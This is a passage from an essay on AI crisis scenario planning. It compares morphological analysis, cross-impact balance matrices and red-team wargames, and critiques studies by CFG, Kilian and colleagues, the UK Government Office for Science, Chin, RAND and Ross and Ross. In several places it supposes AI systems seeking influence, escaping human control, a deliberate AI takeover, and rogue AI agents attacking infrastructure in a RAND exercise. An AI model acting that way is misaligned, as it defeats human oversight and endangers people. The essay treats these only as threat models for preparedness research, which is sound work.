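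CFG then narrowed the 210 combinations by judgment. It asked which states of the world its set had to include, and whether changing the other drivers would alter what a policymaker should do. For example, it wanted a scenario in which US-China rivalry escalates, with automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Twelve combinations fit. Alignment is solved in some of them but not in others, which could matter little to a trade ministry but a great deal to an agency preparing for loss of control. Grouping combinations in this way produced about ten narratives. After feedback from a panel of 20 experts, CFG published five scenarios with alternative endings. The scenarios cover a plateau, dominance by large companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid takeoff.

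### Larger and smaller sets

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey attempted something much larger. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the three researchers, from the US National Intelligence University, used 14 drivers, including the speed of AI progress, the type of organisation that develops advanced AI and the strength of international governance. Four drivers have four states and ten have three, which makes 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. (The paper refers to 47 states, but its lists and its multiplication contain 46.)

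The ratings for every state came from a survey of AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums, rather than from a small workshop. The survey produced 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact, where a higher impact score meant a worse effect on society and security. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days, had the highest impact score (0.88) but a likelihood of only 0.45. An AI arms race scored high on both impact (0.86) and likelihood (0.67), as did AI systems that seek influence (0.84 and 0.65). Respondents with only basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while more experienced respondents stayed closer to the average.

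The likelihood scores are better read as ratings of how plausible each state sounded than as probabilities. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 0.66 to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 to it taking longer. Only one of these can be right, so probabilities would add up to no more than 100%, but the scores add up to 151%.

The team then scored each pair of states by averaging the two ratings, so human-level AI (0.51) and a competitive takeoff (0.55) received a joint likelihood of 0.53. But a joint likelihood can't exceed that of the less likely state, which here is 0.51. Averaging also fails to identify contradictory pairs. "Low capability", in which AI barely improves on the systems of 2022, is incompatible with human-level AI within 20 years, but the two would still average 0.35.

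Kilian and colleagues included a separate step to remove inconsistent pairs, and report that 1,120 pairs remained. But 14 drivers with these states form only 981 pairs, so the 1,120 must include duplicates or pairs of states from the same driver. This makes it hard to tell how many real contradictions the step removed. A clustering program then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the team built a scenario from each group. The scenarios range from "Balancing Act", a slow and fragmented future, to "Emergence", in which an arms race ends in a fast takeoff outside the West. They are readable and quite varied. However, similar scores are not evidence that the states in a group belong together, and nobody filtered the 15 million whole combinations.

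In the comments on *AI Alternative Futures*, an online request for survey participants, the project's organiser called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said it was teaching him what not to do. The paper also acknowledges that some states are not mutually exclusive, so multiplying the numbers of states counts some futures more than once. For example, if technology companies become monopolies during an arms race between governments, that future belongs to two combinations.

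The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) draws on a far smaller set of combinations. Officials developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, they grouped 27 uncertainties into five drivers: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Each driver had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The officials tested every outcome against every other and cut the list to 13 combinations. Experts then voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting.

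Checking pairs saved no effort in this case. Five drivers with two states each require 40 pair judgments but make only 32 combinations, so the team could have read every combination in full with less effort. The pair method only starts to save judgments with six two-state drivers, which make 64 combinations and 60 pairs.

As with CFG, usefulness affected the choice. The officials wanted scenarios that would test policies, so they left out largely benign futures and any new action by the UK government.

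The updated version, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six drivers. Reviewers had pointed out that the old use driver mixed up how widely people adopt AI with what it does to their jobs, so the team made labour displacement a separate driver. The security driver still mixes loss of control with misuse. At one end of its scale, AI systems evade control and malicious use is widespread, and at the other end neither problem is severe. A world in which AI obeys its users perfectly but some users are terrorists has no clear place on that scale. This is a serious gap for crisis planning because misuse and loss of control need different responses.

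The update also generally assumes that people adopt AI more as it becomes more capable, although the team concedes that adoption could stay low even if capability is high. The earlier set included such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use.

These sets describe whole futures, but the same arithmetic works for individual risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks along seven dimensions:

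- whether someone intends the harm;
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- whether people, AI or both are the source;
- whether one AI agent or several are involved;
- whether the causal path is linear;
- whether the harm spills over to outsiders;
- whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect.

One dimension has three values and the others have two, so there are 192 possible profiles.

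Chin profiles six widely discussed risks, from biological and other unconventional weapons to geopolitical conflict, and marks some dimensions as "variable". Even if "variable" includes every value of a dimension, the six risks cover at most 40 of the 192 profiles. Some of the other 152 are of interest, though many may not be. One is an accident in which several AI systems interact, the effects compound and bystanders are harmed directly, which closely matches Gruetzemacher's example of AI systems draining a power grid. Chin does not claim that the six risks are exhaustive, and the empty profiles can prompt new scenarios, as empty categories in a catalogue can.

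However, the dimensions don't separate every risk. A cyberattack that an AI system carries out alone has the same profile as a deliberate AI takeover.

The number of combinations in these studies is almost unrelated to the number of scenarios or risks the researchers finally describe. The table lists the number of pair judgments that a full check would require.

| Study | Drivers | Combinations | Pair judgments | Final set |
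|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 144 | 5 scenarios |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 981 | 4 scenarios |
| Government Office for Science, first set | 5 | 32 | 40 | 5 scenarios |
| Chin | 7 | 192 | 96 | 6 risks |

### Keeping the whole set

Cutting the list to about five scenarios makes it readable but discards most of the combinations. An alternative is to keep thousands of scenarios and use software to look for patterns in them. *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) describes two such experiments, which RAND carried out for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense.

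One experiment began with an analytical model that was reasonable but untested. Running such a model many times with different inputs produces many scenarios, each with a calculated outcome. The other experiment had no model and began with a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another. The list came from one analyst's thinking and a group brainstorm. This approach is much closer to morphological analysis and has the same drawback, which is that a combination of conditions doesn't include what happens next, so someone has to work that out.

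RAND judged approaches to massive scenario generation by four measures: whether they worked without a good initial model, how many dimensions they considered, how thoroughly they explored the resulting space, and how good the resulting knowledge was. Morphological analysis should do well on the first three, because it needs no model, can include many drivers and lists every combination of them. It is weakest on the last, because a list of 15 million combinations still has to be interpreted. To make sense of their results, the RAND researchers tried several tools, from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input changes the outcome, to filters that draw on data mining and machine learning.

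They concluded that the technique could widen planners' sense of what is possible and identify issues worth testing in games, but that it needed much more development. The experiments tried out ways of generating and interpreting scenarios but did not test whether the technique improved planners' decisions, so these benefits are more hoped for than shown.

None of the four measures compares scenarios with later events. McIntosh (2026), in *My Gunkel-related research was just published in an academic journal*, says that structured sets of scenarios are almost never checked this way, because doing so takes expensive panels of experts whose judgments are subjective. He instead used generative AI to compare the scenarios in a 1976 report by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, with the present world. The AI ranked whole scenarios and their individual elements by how well they fitted.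 Morphological sets suit this method because their parts are already separate and labelled. An AI grader costs little enough to run many times, but like a human grader, it judges with hindsight. It would help to have people grade a sample of the same elements to see how often they agree with the AI.

### Complete within its own limits

A morphological set is exhaustive only in that it includes every combination of the chosen drivers and states, so its coverage can still be poor. The method appeals mainly because it seems to leave nothing out. *AI Alternative Futures* describes its 15 million combinations as extremely comprehensive, and *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a version of the same project with 13 drivers instead of 14, goes further and calls its own millions "comprehensive and exhaustive". Yet adding a driver with three states to either set would split every combination into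 three that are now listed as one.

The most serious gap is a driver that the team dropped or never considered. CFG replies that dropped factors still act through the drivers it kept, and that outside experts can point out blind spots. The first point has some force. A theft of model weights, for example, would matter partly because it let China catch up or put a powerful model on the open internet, and CFG has drivers for both. But a crisis planner would treat the theft itself as the emergency and its effect on the US lead as secondary. CFG evidently needed some of the missing factors too, since it set Taiwan aside as a driver but then included an invasion of Taiwan in its storyline "Hot War".

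Keeping all 25 candidates would have been possible. As yes-or-no drivers, they make about 33.6 million combinations but need only 1,200 pair judgments, which would take a few days. Choosing from the millions of combinations that remain after filtering would be harder.

A related problem is that most of these drivers describe the world in which a crisis might happen, not the crisis itself. CFG's diplomacy scenario depends on a major AI incident, but none of the nine drivers specifies what kind of incident occurs, who notices it or who can stop it. A planner who wants a list of crises would do better to start with drivers such as the source of the threat, how fast it spreads and who has the authority to intervene, and to use a set like CFG's as background.

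Coarse states also hide differences. CFG counts its guardrails as inadequate if misuse could kill more than a million people, cause more than $100 billion in damage or shift election outcomes by more than 3%. An engineered pandemic and a manipulated election are therefore the same state of the same driver, although they would involve almost entirely different parts of a government. The Government Office for Science admits that its two-outcome drivers were an "unrealistically binary simplification". It used the extremes only while narrowing the list, and restored the detail when writing the narratives. This works for the scenarios that survive the narrowing, but it can't recover a moderate future that was lost because the extremes on either side of it looked implausible.

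Giving each driver more states adds less work to filtering the combinations than to using them. If CFG's nine drivers had three states each instead of two, the number of pair judgments would rise from 144 to 324, while the number of combinations would rise from 512 to 19,683.

Pair judgments can also miss a conflict among three or more states. Suppose each of three developers might control 40% of the world's AI chips. Any two could do so together, but all three would need 120% of the supply. Every pair passes, so the impossible combination stays on the list. CFG addressed this by examining triplets too, and its exclusion concerning the front-runner involves three states. Checking every triplet in the ten-driver example would take 15,000 judgments, or about 250 hours at a minute each. Nine yes-or-no drivers produce 672 triplets but only 512 combinations, so reading each combination in full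 is the better check.

Many combinations are possible but a little hard to believe at every step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that sceptics of detailed AI scenarios raise this objection, arguing that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Defenders reply that spelling out the steps forces critics to say which one they reject. This helps in an argument about a single scenario, but it doesn't answer the objection, because sceptics can accept every step and still doubt the whole. Grading pairs from 0 to 3 helps a little, because a team can flag combinations that rely on many low-scoring pairs.

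Finally, a combination does not show the order of events. For example, a world with both automated AI research and a reliable alignment method is the same combination whichever came first. If the alignment method came first, the world may have been safe throughout. If automation came two years earlier, increasingly capable systems had goals that nobody could verify during those two years, and a loss-of-control crisis would most likely have happened then.

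Practitioners deal with this by adding the sequence afterwards. CFG drafted its scenarios year by year, let several of them share an opening, and separated them at a decisive event. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the guardrails on the open-weight model hold at first but fail within months, so one driver changes state mid-story. CFG's experts also persuaded it that an arms race could settle into a long standoff instead of open conflict, so it wrote both endings. None of the nine drivers captures that difference. Chin instead draws a flowchart for each risk. In the biological example, a developer releases a design tool, a malicious actor uses it to design and produce a pathogen, and the pathogen's release causes mass casualties. Each step shows crisis planners a point where someone could intervene.

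Both solutions depend on writers who can think of a good sequence, and each covers only a few cases. The pair judgments help these writers little because they record only whether two states are compatible. Cross-impact matrices add information on whether one state promotes the other, and how strongly.

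## Cross-impact matrices: calculating which combinations hold together

A morphological analysis keeps the combination of fast AI progress and low international rivalry because the two can coexist, even if fast progress would soon increase rivalry. A cross-impact matrix records that influence, and a calculation adds up all the influences on each driver.

### Events that change one another's odds

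The method began as a card game called *Future*, which Gordon and Helmer designed as a promotional gift for the aluminium company Kaiser's 100th anniversary. Gordon (1994) explains in *Cross-Impact Method* that each card named a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much more or less likely it made other events.

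In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the game into a computer program. The user lists events, gives each an initial probability of happening by a certain date, and estimates how strongly each event would promote or hinder each of the others. The program picks an event at random and uses a random number to determine whether it happens. If it does, the program adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. The program repeats this process until it has gone through every event. After a thousand runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its new probability.

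Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sets out the adjustment. In a simplified notation, an event with probability P moves to a new probability P′:

P′ = P ± s × P × (1 − P)

The sign is plus if the influence promotes the event and minus if it hinders it. The factor s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the influence multiplied by the fraction of the period left when the influence begins. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it works poorly for catastrophes because even the strongest influence raises a 1% probability only to 1.99%. Later versions multiply the odds instead, so an influence that multiplies them by 20 raises a 1% probability to about 17%.

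Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport, using their own estimates for both. Among the transport modes, the probability of fast underground trains rose the most. These trials showed that the program worked, but not that the adjusted probabilities were better than the initial ones. Some applications rest on the assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones, which Gordon still called "unproved" in 1994.

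### Why the probabilities rarely fit together

Two initial probabilities limit what an expert can consistently say about the link between the events. Suppose event A has a probability of 50% and event B 60%. In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. The probability of A given B is therefore at least 10/60, or 17%, and at most 50/60, or 83%. In general:

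(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. An expert who answers 10% has contradicted one of her earlier estimates and has to decide which to change. Gordon considers this kind of discovery one of the main benefits of the exercise.

Answers can pass this check and still conflict. In an example Gordon gives about the chemical industry, the probability of a sixfold growth in the use of plastics is 15%, and the probability of increased government intervention in innovation is 20%. If plastics grow, the probability of intervention rises to 30%. If the government intervenes, the probability of the growth in plastics falls to 10%. Both answers are within the limits, but the first implies that both events happen in 4.5% of futures (0.15 × 0.30) and the second implies 2% (0.20 × 0.10). The rules of probability require these two figures to be equal, so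 if growth in plastics makes intervention more likely, intervention must also make growth in plastics more likely.

Yet the two answers make sense as causal claims, because more plastic provokes regulation and regulation holds plastic back. The question "If A occurs, what is the probability of B?" is ambiguous. It can mean how likely B is across all the futures in which A happens at some point, or how A affects B if A happens first. Schindler reports that two critics of the method, Mitchell and Tydeman, found that such questions frequently confused respondents, who often leaned towards the causal reading, to which the ordinary rules don't directly apply.

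Schindler then ran his own trial, using an invented crisis in South Asia. Ten respondents considered six events, such as a Soviet naval build-up in the Indian Ocean, and answered five questions about each of the 15 pairs. He used a version of the method that asks explicitly which event comes first, so the causal reading should not have been a problem. But when he averaged the answers and calculated the probability of each possible sequence, he got impossible values, below 0 or above 1, for all 15 pairs. As a result, he could not complete the analysis the trial was meant to test.

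Averaging may have caused part of the problem, since the averages of ten people's answers can be incoherent even when each person's answers are coherent. Respondents also complained of monotony and tortuous wording. They had four days to answer 75 questions, which is a long time in a crisis. The burden grows quickly with the number of events, and Gordon warns that participants may well fall asleep before they finish. His standard version needs 90 conditional judgments for ten events and 1,560 for 40.

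### Scores instead of probabilities

Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance analysis, the variant from 2006, avoids these contradictions by not asking for probabilities at all. Experts give each influence a whole-number score from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no effect. To test a combination, the analyst takes each driver in turn and adds up the scores that the chosen states of all the other drivers give to each of its possible states:

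support for state l of driver j = sum, over every other driver i, of the score from i's chosen state to l

The combination is consistent if no driver has a state with more support than the one chosen. Ties are allowed.

This example uses three drivers with two states each: AI progress is fast or slow, international rivalry is high or low, and a safety agreement exists or doesn't. The scores below are invented.

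| If this state holds | Effect on fast progress | Effect on high rivalry | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | +1 |
| High rivalry | +2 | – | −2 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | – | +2 |
| Agreement | −2 | −2 | – |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | – |

Effects on the opposite states have the opposite sign, so fast progress gives −2 to low rivalry. Progress should therefore be fast if the total for fast progress is positive and slow if it is negative, and it can be either if the total is zero.

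The combination of fast progress, high rivalry and no agreement is consistent because every driver is in its best-supported state. Fast progress receives +2 from high rivalry and +1 from the lack of an agreement, a total of +3. High rivalry receives +2 and +1, also a total of +3. An agreement would receive −1 and −2, a total of −3, so its absence has more support. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations.

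| Combination | Fast progress | High rivalry | Agreement | Drivers in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, no agreement | +3 | +3 | −3 | None: consistent |
| Fast, high, agreement | 0 | 0 | −3 | Agreement |
| Fast, low, no agreement | 0 | +3 | +1 | Rivalry, agreement |
| Fast, low, agreement | −3 | 0 | +1 | Progress |
| Slow, high, no agreement | +3 | 0 | −1 | Progress |
| Slow, high, agreement | 0 | −3 | −1 | Rivalry, agreement |
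| Slow, low, no agreement | 0 | 0 | +3 | Agreement |
| Slow, low, agreement | −3 | −3 | +3 | None: consistent |

The two combinations that remain are an arms race and a calm world with a treaty. A morphological filter would probably have kept all eight, since no two of these states rule each other out.

The remaining combinations have no state in common. This tends to happen when influences reinforce one another. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) treats such "bipolar" results as a practical problem and discusses their causes and remedies. They matter for crisis planning because they leave out mixed combinations, including one in which a treaty exists but rivalry is high and someone may be about to break it.

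### How much depends on a single score

Suppose one expert disagrees about the treaty. She thinks an agreement would speed up AI progress, because governments would pool their research and investors would worry less about sudden bans. She changes the agreement's effect on fast progress from −2 to +2 and changes nothing else.

The arms race still holds together, since it contains no agreement. In the calm world, fast progress now receives −1 from low rivalry and +2 from the agreement. Its total of +1 makes it better supported than slow progress, so the combination fails. It is replaced by fast progress with low rivalry and an agreement. The totals there are +1 for fast progress, 0 for high rivalry and +1 for an agreement, and the 0 is a tie between high and low rivalry, which is allowed. Changing one score has replaced a world in which a treaty delays dangerous systems with one in which they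 arrive quickly under a treaty, and a planner would need different crisis plans for the two.

Most changes have less effect. If the treaty's score is anywhere from −3 to 0, the original pair survives, and at exactly +1 both treaty worlds do. The small matrix contains 12 scores, each of which could take six other values. Of these 72 possible changes, 26 alter the list of survivors, and all 26 move a score by at least three points. So if an expert wavers between +1 and +2 on one score, the choice won't change the list, provided the other scores stay the same. The changes that do alter the list are mostly disagreements over whether an influence helps or hinders, which experts could easily have on a subject as new as AI treaties.

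Several small errors can add up, though. Moving low rivalry's effect on fast progress from −1 to +1 changes nothing by itself, and neither does moving the agreement's effect from −2 to 0, but together they produce the same switch. Larger matrices contain many more scores that could be wrong together. Gordon sensibly recommends changing doubtful judgments one at a time and rerunning the calculation, so that experts spend their time on the scores that affect the result, but this would miss such a pair.

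Averaging the experts' scores can hide a dispute. If half of them give −2 and half give +2, the average is 0. That leaves only the original two scenarios and drops the fast world with a treaty, although half the panel's scores support it. Weimer-Jehle describes several ways to handle dissent, one of which is to evaluate a set of matrices and keep the scenarios that are consistent in a minimum number of them, called a quorum. For a crisis list, the quorum should probably be low, because a scenario that follows from one competent expert's view is at least worth considering.

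### A test on the IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known test of whether the method improves coverage comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios based on four storylines about population, economic growth, technology and governance. Experts wrote the storylines largely by judgment, and climate modellers relied on them for the next decade.

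In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) reassessed these scenarios using a cross-impact matrix. They treated the main assumptions as drivers, scored the influences between them, and calculated the consistency of every possible combination, including those the IPCC had not used. The published scenarios varied widely in consistency. Some highly consistent futures were poorly represented, especially those in which incomes grow quickly and the energy system stays carbon-intensive.

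This result is encouraging for a planner who wants to know what a list leaves out. A large group of experts had worked on the scenarios for years, and a fairly simple calculation still revealed a neglected type of future that mattered for policy. Growth fuelled by coal is easy to imagine, so the omission probably has more to do with how people choose a small set of contrasting stories than with a lack of imagination.

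But the test compared the published scenarios with another set of judgments, not with events. If the matrix was wrong about what supports carbon-intensive growth, the published scenarios may not have had a gap. Hindsight may also have helped the test find one, because global coal use had risen steeply since the IPCC report. A stronger test would take a matrix that experts had completed before the outcome was known, and check whether the world later moved into combinations that the matrix favoured and the storytellers had missed.

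Outside experts could run the same check on AI scenarios. They could score how the Centre for Future Generations' nine drivers influence one another, then see which consistent combinations its five scenarios leave out.

### Language models in place of experts

Scoring takes twice as many judgments as checking compatibility, because the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A. The nine yes-or-no drivers that needed 144 pair judgments would need 288 scores, or 144 if the team used the opposite-sign shortcut. With more states per driver, the number of scores soon exceeds what a busy panel will complete.

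Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave the whole job to one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It simulated five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required one answer on each item. The panel chose 15 drivers with three states each, which make 14,348,907 combinations and require 1,890 scores. It also rated its confidence in every score from 1 to 5.

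A program then used those confidence ratings to decide how much to vary each score in the matrix. Scores with a confidence of 5 barely changed, while those with a confidence of 1 could shift by a point or two. The program generated 10,000 altered matrices, added random shocks, and traced how the combination of states would develop from 2025 to 2050 in each. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one that reaches net-zero emissions with little use of hydrogen. The panel's instructions favoured pathways that reach net zero, so its choice is weak evidence of which future is likely.

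Ross and Ross expect the approach to produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. Their transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and a reader can look up the argument behind any score. Few human workshops leave such a record. The written argument may not be the model's actual reason for choosing a score, but a reviewer can still dispute it.

Ross and Ross did not compare the model's scores with those of human experts, and they did not report repeating the workshop to see whether the model would give the same scores. The 10,000 runs can't replace either check, because they all start from the same matrix. If the model would have scored an influence +2 instead of −2 in a second workshop, but had rated its confidence in −2 as 5, hardly any of the runs would reveal the problem.

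Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that both comparisons are necessary. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) put the questions of a security survey to several language models repeatedly and compared their answers with those of six human experts. Even the most stable models were far from fully consistent across repetitions, and different models agreed only moderately. Their answers had low similarity to the experts' answers, and in most cases zero. However, the experts also disagreed a good deal among themselves, so the models had no settled human view to match. The questions were not about cross-impacts either, and models may do better or worse on those.

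A team that wants to use a model could run the workshop several times with different models, and ask people to score a random sample of perhaps 100 influences without seeing the models' answers. Where the models and the people agree on the sign, the score is probably good enough, because small changes in scores tend to matter little. The people could then spend their time on the rest. A model's forecasting record would be a poor substitute for this check, because cross-impact scores, unlike forecasts, can never be compared with an outcome.

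### From global crises to AI crises

The most ambitious matrix relevant to crises models the whole world. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes this model, which is the core of the Canadian research centre's work on "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems interact. The model has ten drivers, each representing one global system with three to five possible states. Global governance, for example, can be minimal engagement, consolidation into blocs, multilateral cooperation or "thick" global governance. Analysts score how each state of one system promotes or inhibits each state of the others, drawing on literature reviews, expert consultations and their own estimates. A program called ScenarioWizard then tests every combination.

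The model therefore has between 59,049 and 9,765,625 combinations and needs between 810 and 2,250 scores, depending on how many systems have three states and how many have five. The Cascade Institute's description covers the design but gives no results, so it is too early to judge what the model contributes. At this scale, each driver has to summarise a great deal. A single state for all of global governance can't represent a world in which countries cooperate on pandemics but not on AI, which is roughly the distinction an AI planner would need.

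Cross-impact studies have covered politically sensitive subjects. Gordon cites a CIA analysis of the future of Rhodesia, and Weimer-Jehle's book includes an application to the Iran nuclear deal. A published cross-impact balance matrix for AI crises does not seem to exist, but there is material to build one from. The Centre for Future Generations has written definitions of its drivers, and some of the combinations it excludes, such as an escalated rivalry without automated AI research, reflect judgments about how one driver influences another. In a matrix, the lack of automated research might instead give −2 to an escalated rivalry, and a narrow American lead together with the lack of a treaty could outweigh that score. Whether the combination held together would then depend on all the drivers in the scenario rather than on one pair.

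Such a matrix would still miss influences that depend on a third driver. An agreement might slow AI progress when rivalry is low but push it into secret laboratories when rivalry is high, and the matrix allows only one score for both cases. Ross and Ross dealt with a similar problem by adding a special rule that fast permitting does more for the electricity grid if public acceptance is also high. A few such rules are manageable, but a planner has to suspect an interaction before writing a rule for it, and Gordon warned that collecting judgments on triplets in general would be far more complex.

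### Consistent is not the same as likely

A consistent combination has no internal pressure to change, but it may still be very improbable. Song, Zhang and Lu (2025) acknowledge this in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency*, a paper on energy scenarios, but defend the method as a way to screen out incoherent assumptions before anyone builds a detailed model on them. In the worked example, the scores don't indicate whether the arms race is more probable than the calm world. Even the shares of runs that Ross and Ross report, which look like probabilities, describe how often the judgments in the model lead to an outcome.

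A more serious objection for crisis planning is that the method discards unstable combinations, and crises often begin in them. For example, a breakthrough could make AI progress suddenly fast while rivalry is still low and no agreement exists. Two of the three drivers are then under pressure to change, so the calculation discards the combination. Yet an accident or a theft may do the most damage in that short period, before governments have reacted.

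Defenders reply that the matrix also shows where an unstable combination leads, which is a good partial answer. The analyst moves every driver to its best-supported state, leaves tied drivers alone, and repeats until nothing changes or the states start to cycle. In the worked example, the calm world recovers from any single shock (faster progress, greater rivalry or the agreement's collapse), but any two together lead to the arms race. Even with rough scores, this helps planners by suggesting which discarded combinations deserve their own scenarios.

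An analyst can also fix the state of one driver. For example, if a breakthrough is irreversible, progress stays fast regardless of the other drivers, and only rivalry and the agreement need to be in their best-supported states. Two combinations are then consistent: the arms race, and a world with fast progress, low rivalry and an agreement, which was inconsistent in the original calculation. Weimer-Jehle's book covers this kind of intervention analysis, including scenarios that begin with a surprise.

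These replies assume that the influences stay the same. Weimer-Jehle lists the assumption of stable trends as a limitation of the method, and Ross and Ross acknowledge that their shocks only disturb a system that keeps moving toward a balance. A real break, such as an AI system escaping human control, could change how the other drivers affect one another. Ross and Ross think that modelling such a break would take fundamental extensions of the method. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at ZIRIUS, University of Stuttgart, where Weimer-Jehle works, lists a project on multi-stage scenarios that include disruptions and changes of path.

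The steps in the calculation also have no dates, and their order can change the outcome. In the earlier example, a sudden breakthrough comes when rivalry is low and there is no agreement. If rivalry rises first, the result is the arms race, and no agreement follows. If governments sign an agreement first, it slows progress, rivalry stays low and the calm world returns. The scores are the same in both cases, and which response comes first depends on what officials notice, whom they call and what they have the power to do at the time.

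## Red-team wargames: what AI exercises have shown

In a wargame, people play those officials and make the decisions themselves. Whether rivalry rises before governments sign a treaty then depends on what the players notice and do.

### How a game runs

A game starts with a briefing on the opening situation. Players form teams that represent governments, companies or other groups, and a red team plays the adversary. In each turn the teams decide what to do, and an umpire works out the results. The umpire can also announce new events, called "injects", such as a second attack or a leaked document. After the last turn, players and organisers review what the teams did and why.

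*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams play the US and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. No team is formally the red team, because any team may act against the others. Each turn, a team can take two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

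How a game unfolds depends a lot on the facilitator's judgment. The game's three facilitators differed, for instance, in how they handled a government's attempt to nationalise a company. Larger wargames often have a "white cell", a group whose only job is to umpire, partly so that players don't suspect the facilitator of steering the story. But a full-scale wargame can take a year to plan, while organisers can repeat a two-hour exercise with a new group a week later.

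Some games explore a problem, some train the players and some test a hypothesis, and a design that suits one purpose may not suit another. Organisers can improve the scenario between sessions of an exploratory game, but to test a hypothesis they have to keep it fixed, change one factor at a time and play many times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the US national laboratory Lawrence Livermore, write that most of the supposedly analytic games they have reviewed fell short of this standard, for example because they had too few control games.

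Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, designed partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. This is a reason for caution about its strategic findings, because a facilitator who wants to teach players about AI races has a motive to let one develop.

### One session, one path

Suppose three teams have three options each. Their moves can combine in 27 ways (3 × 3 × 3) in a single turn and 531,441 ways (27⁴) over four turns. One session follows one of these paths. If the umpire also rolls dice once a turn to decide whether something succeeds or fails, there are about 8.5 million paths (54⁴). A group that played every week for a year would play through about 0.01% of the 531,441 paths possible without dice.

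Sampling is less hopeless than this suggests, because many paths contain moves that no sensible player would make, and many others differ only in details that wouldn't change a plan. A planner mostly needs to see each important kind of outcome once. An outcome that arises in one session out of ten has a 66% chance of not appearing in four sessions, but only a 1% chance of not appearing in 43, the number of Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. A long series of games should therefore find the common outcomes, but one that arises in only one session out of a hundred still has a 65% chance of not appearing in 43 sessions.

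The calculation also assumes that someone has already listed the options, and the best argument for wargames is that players do things that aren't on the list. Morphological analysis and cross-impact matrices can only rearrange the drivers a team has written down, whereas a player can introduce a new one. A single session is enough to add a driver to the next scenario set, because the driver only has to be plausible.

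*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The organisers had prepared questions about who was responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In two of the sessions, players also discussed how the public would react, including whether people might take action against the AI themselves. A planner could make public reaction a driver, with states such as calm, panic and vigilante action.

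Games can also suggest which drivers to drop. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, the designers added teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it, but these teams rarely made much difference. This is weaker evidence, because the umpire decides how much difference a team can make.

### Officials in an AI crisis

The officials in RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. For the ministers, acting against the developer meant admitting that their own policy had failed and damaging a company they considered a strategic asset. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight rival model with few safeguards appeared, so the government could no longer solve the problem through its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

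The players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine one, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. A government could work on all these problems before a crisis, even if nothing like FlowGPT ever exists.

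In Smith and colleagues' exercise, players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They were told that an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading through computer systems worldwide.

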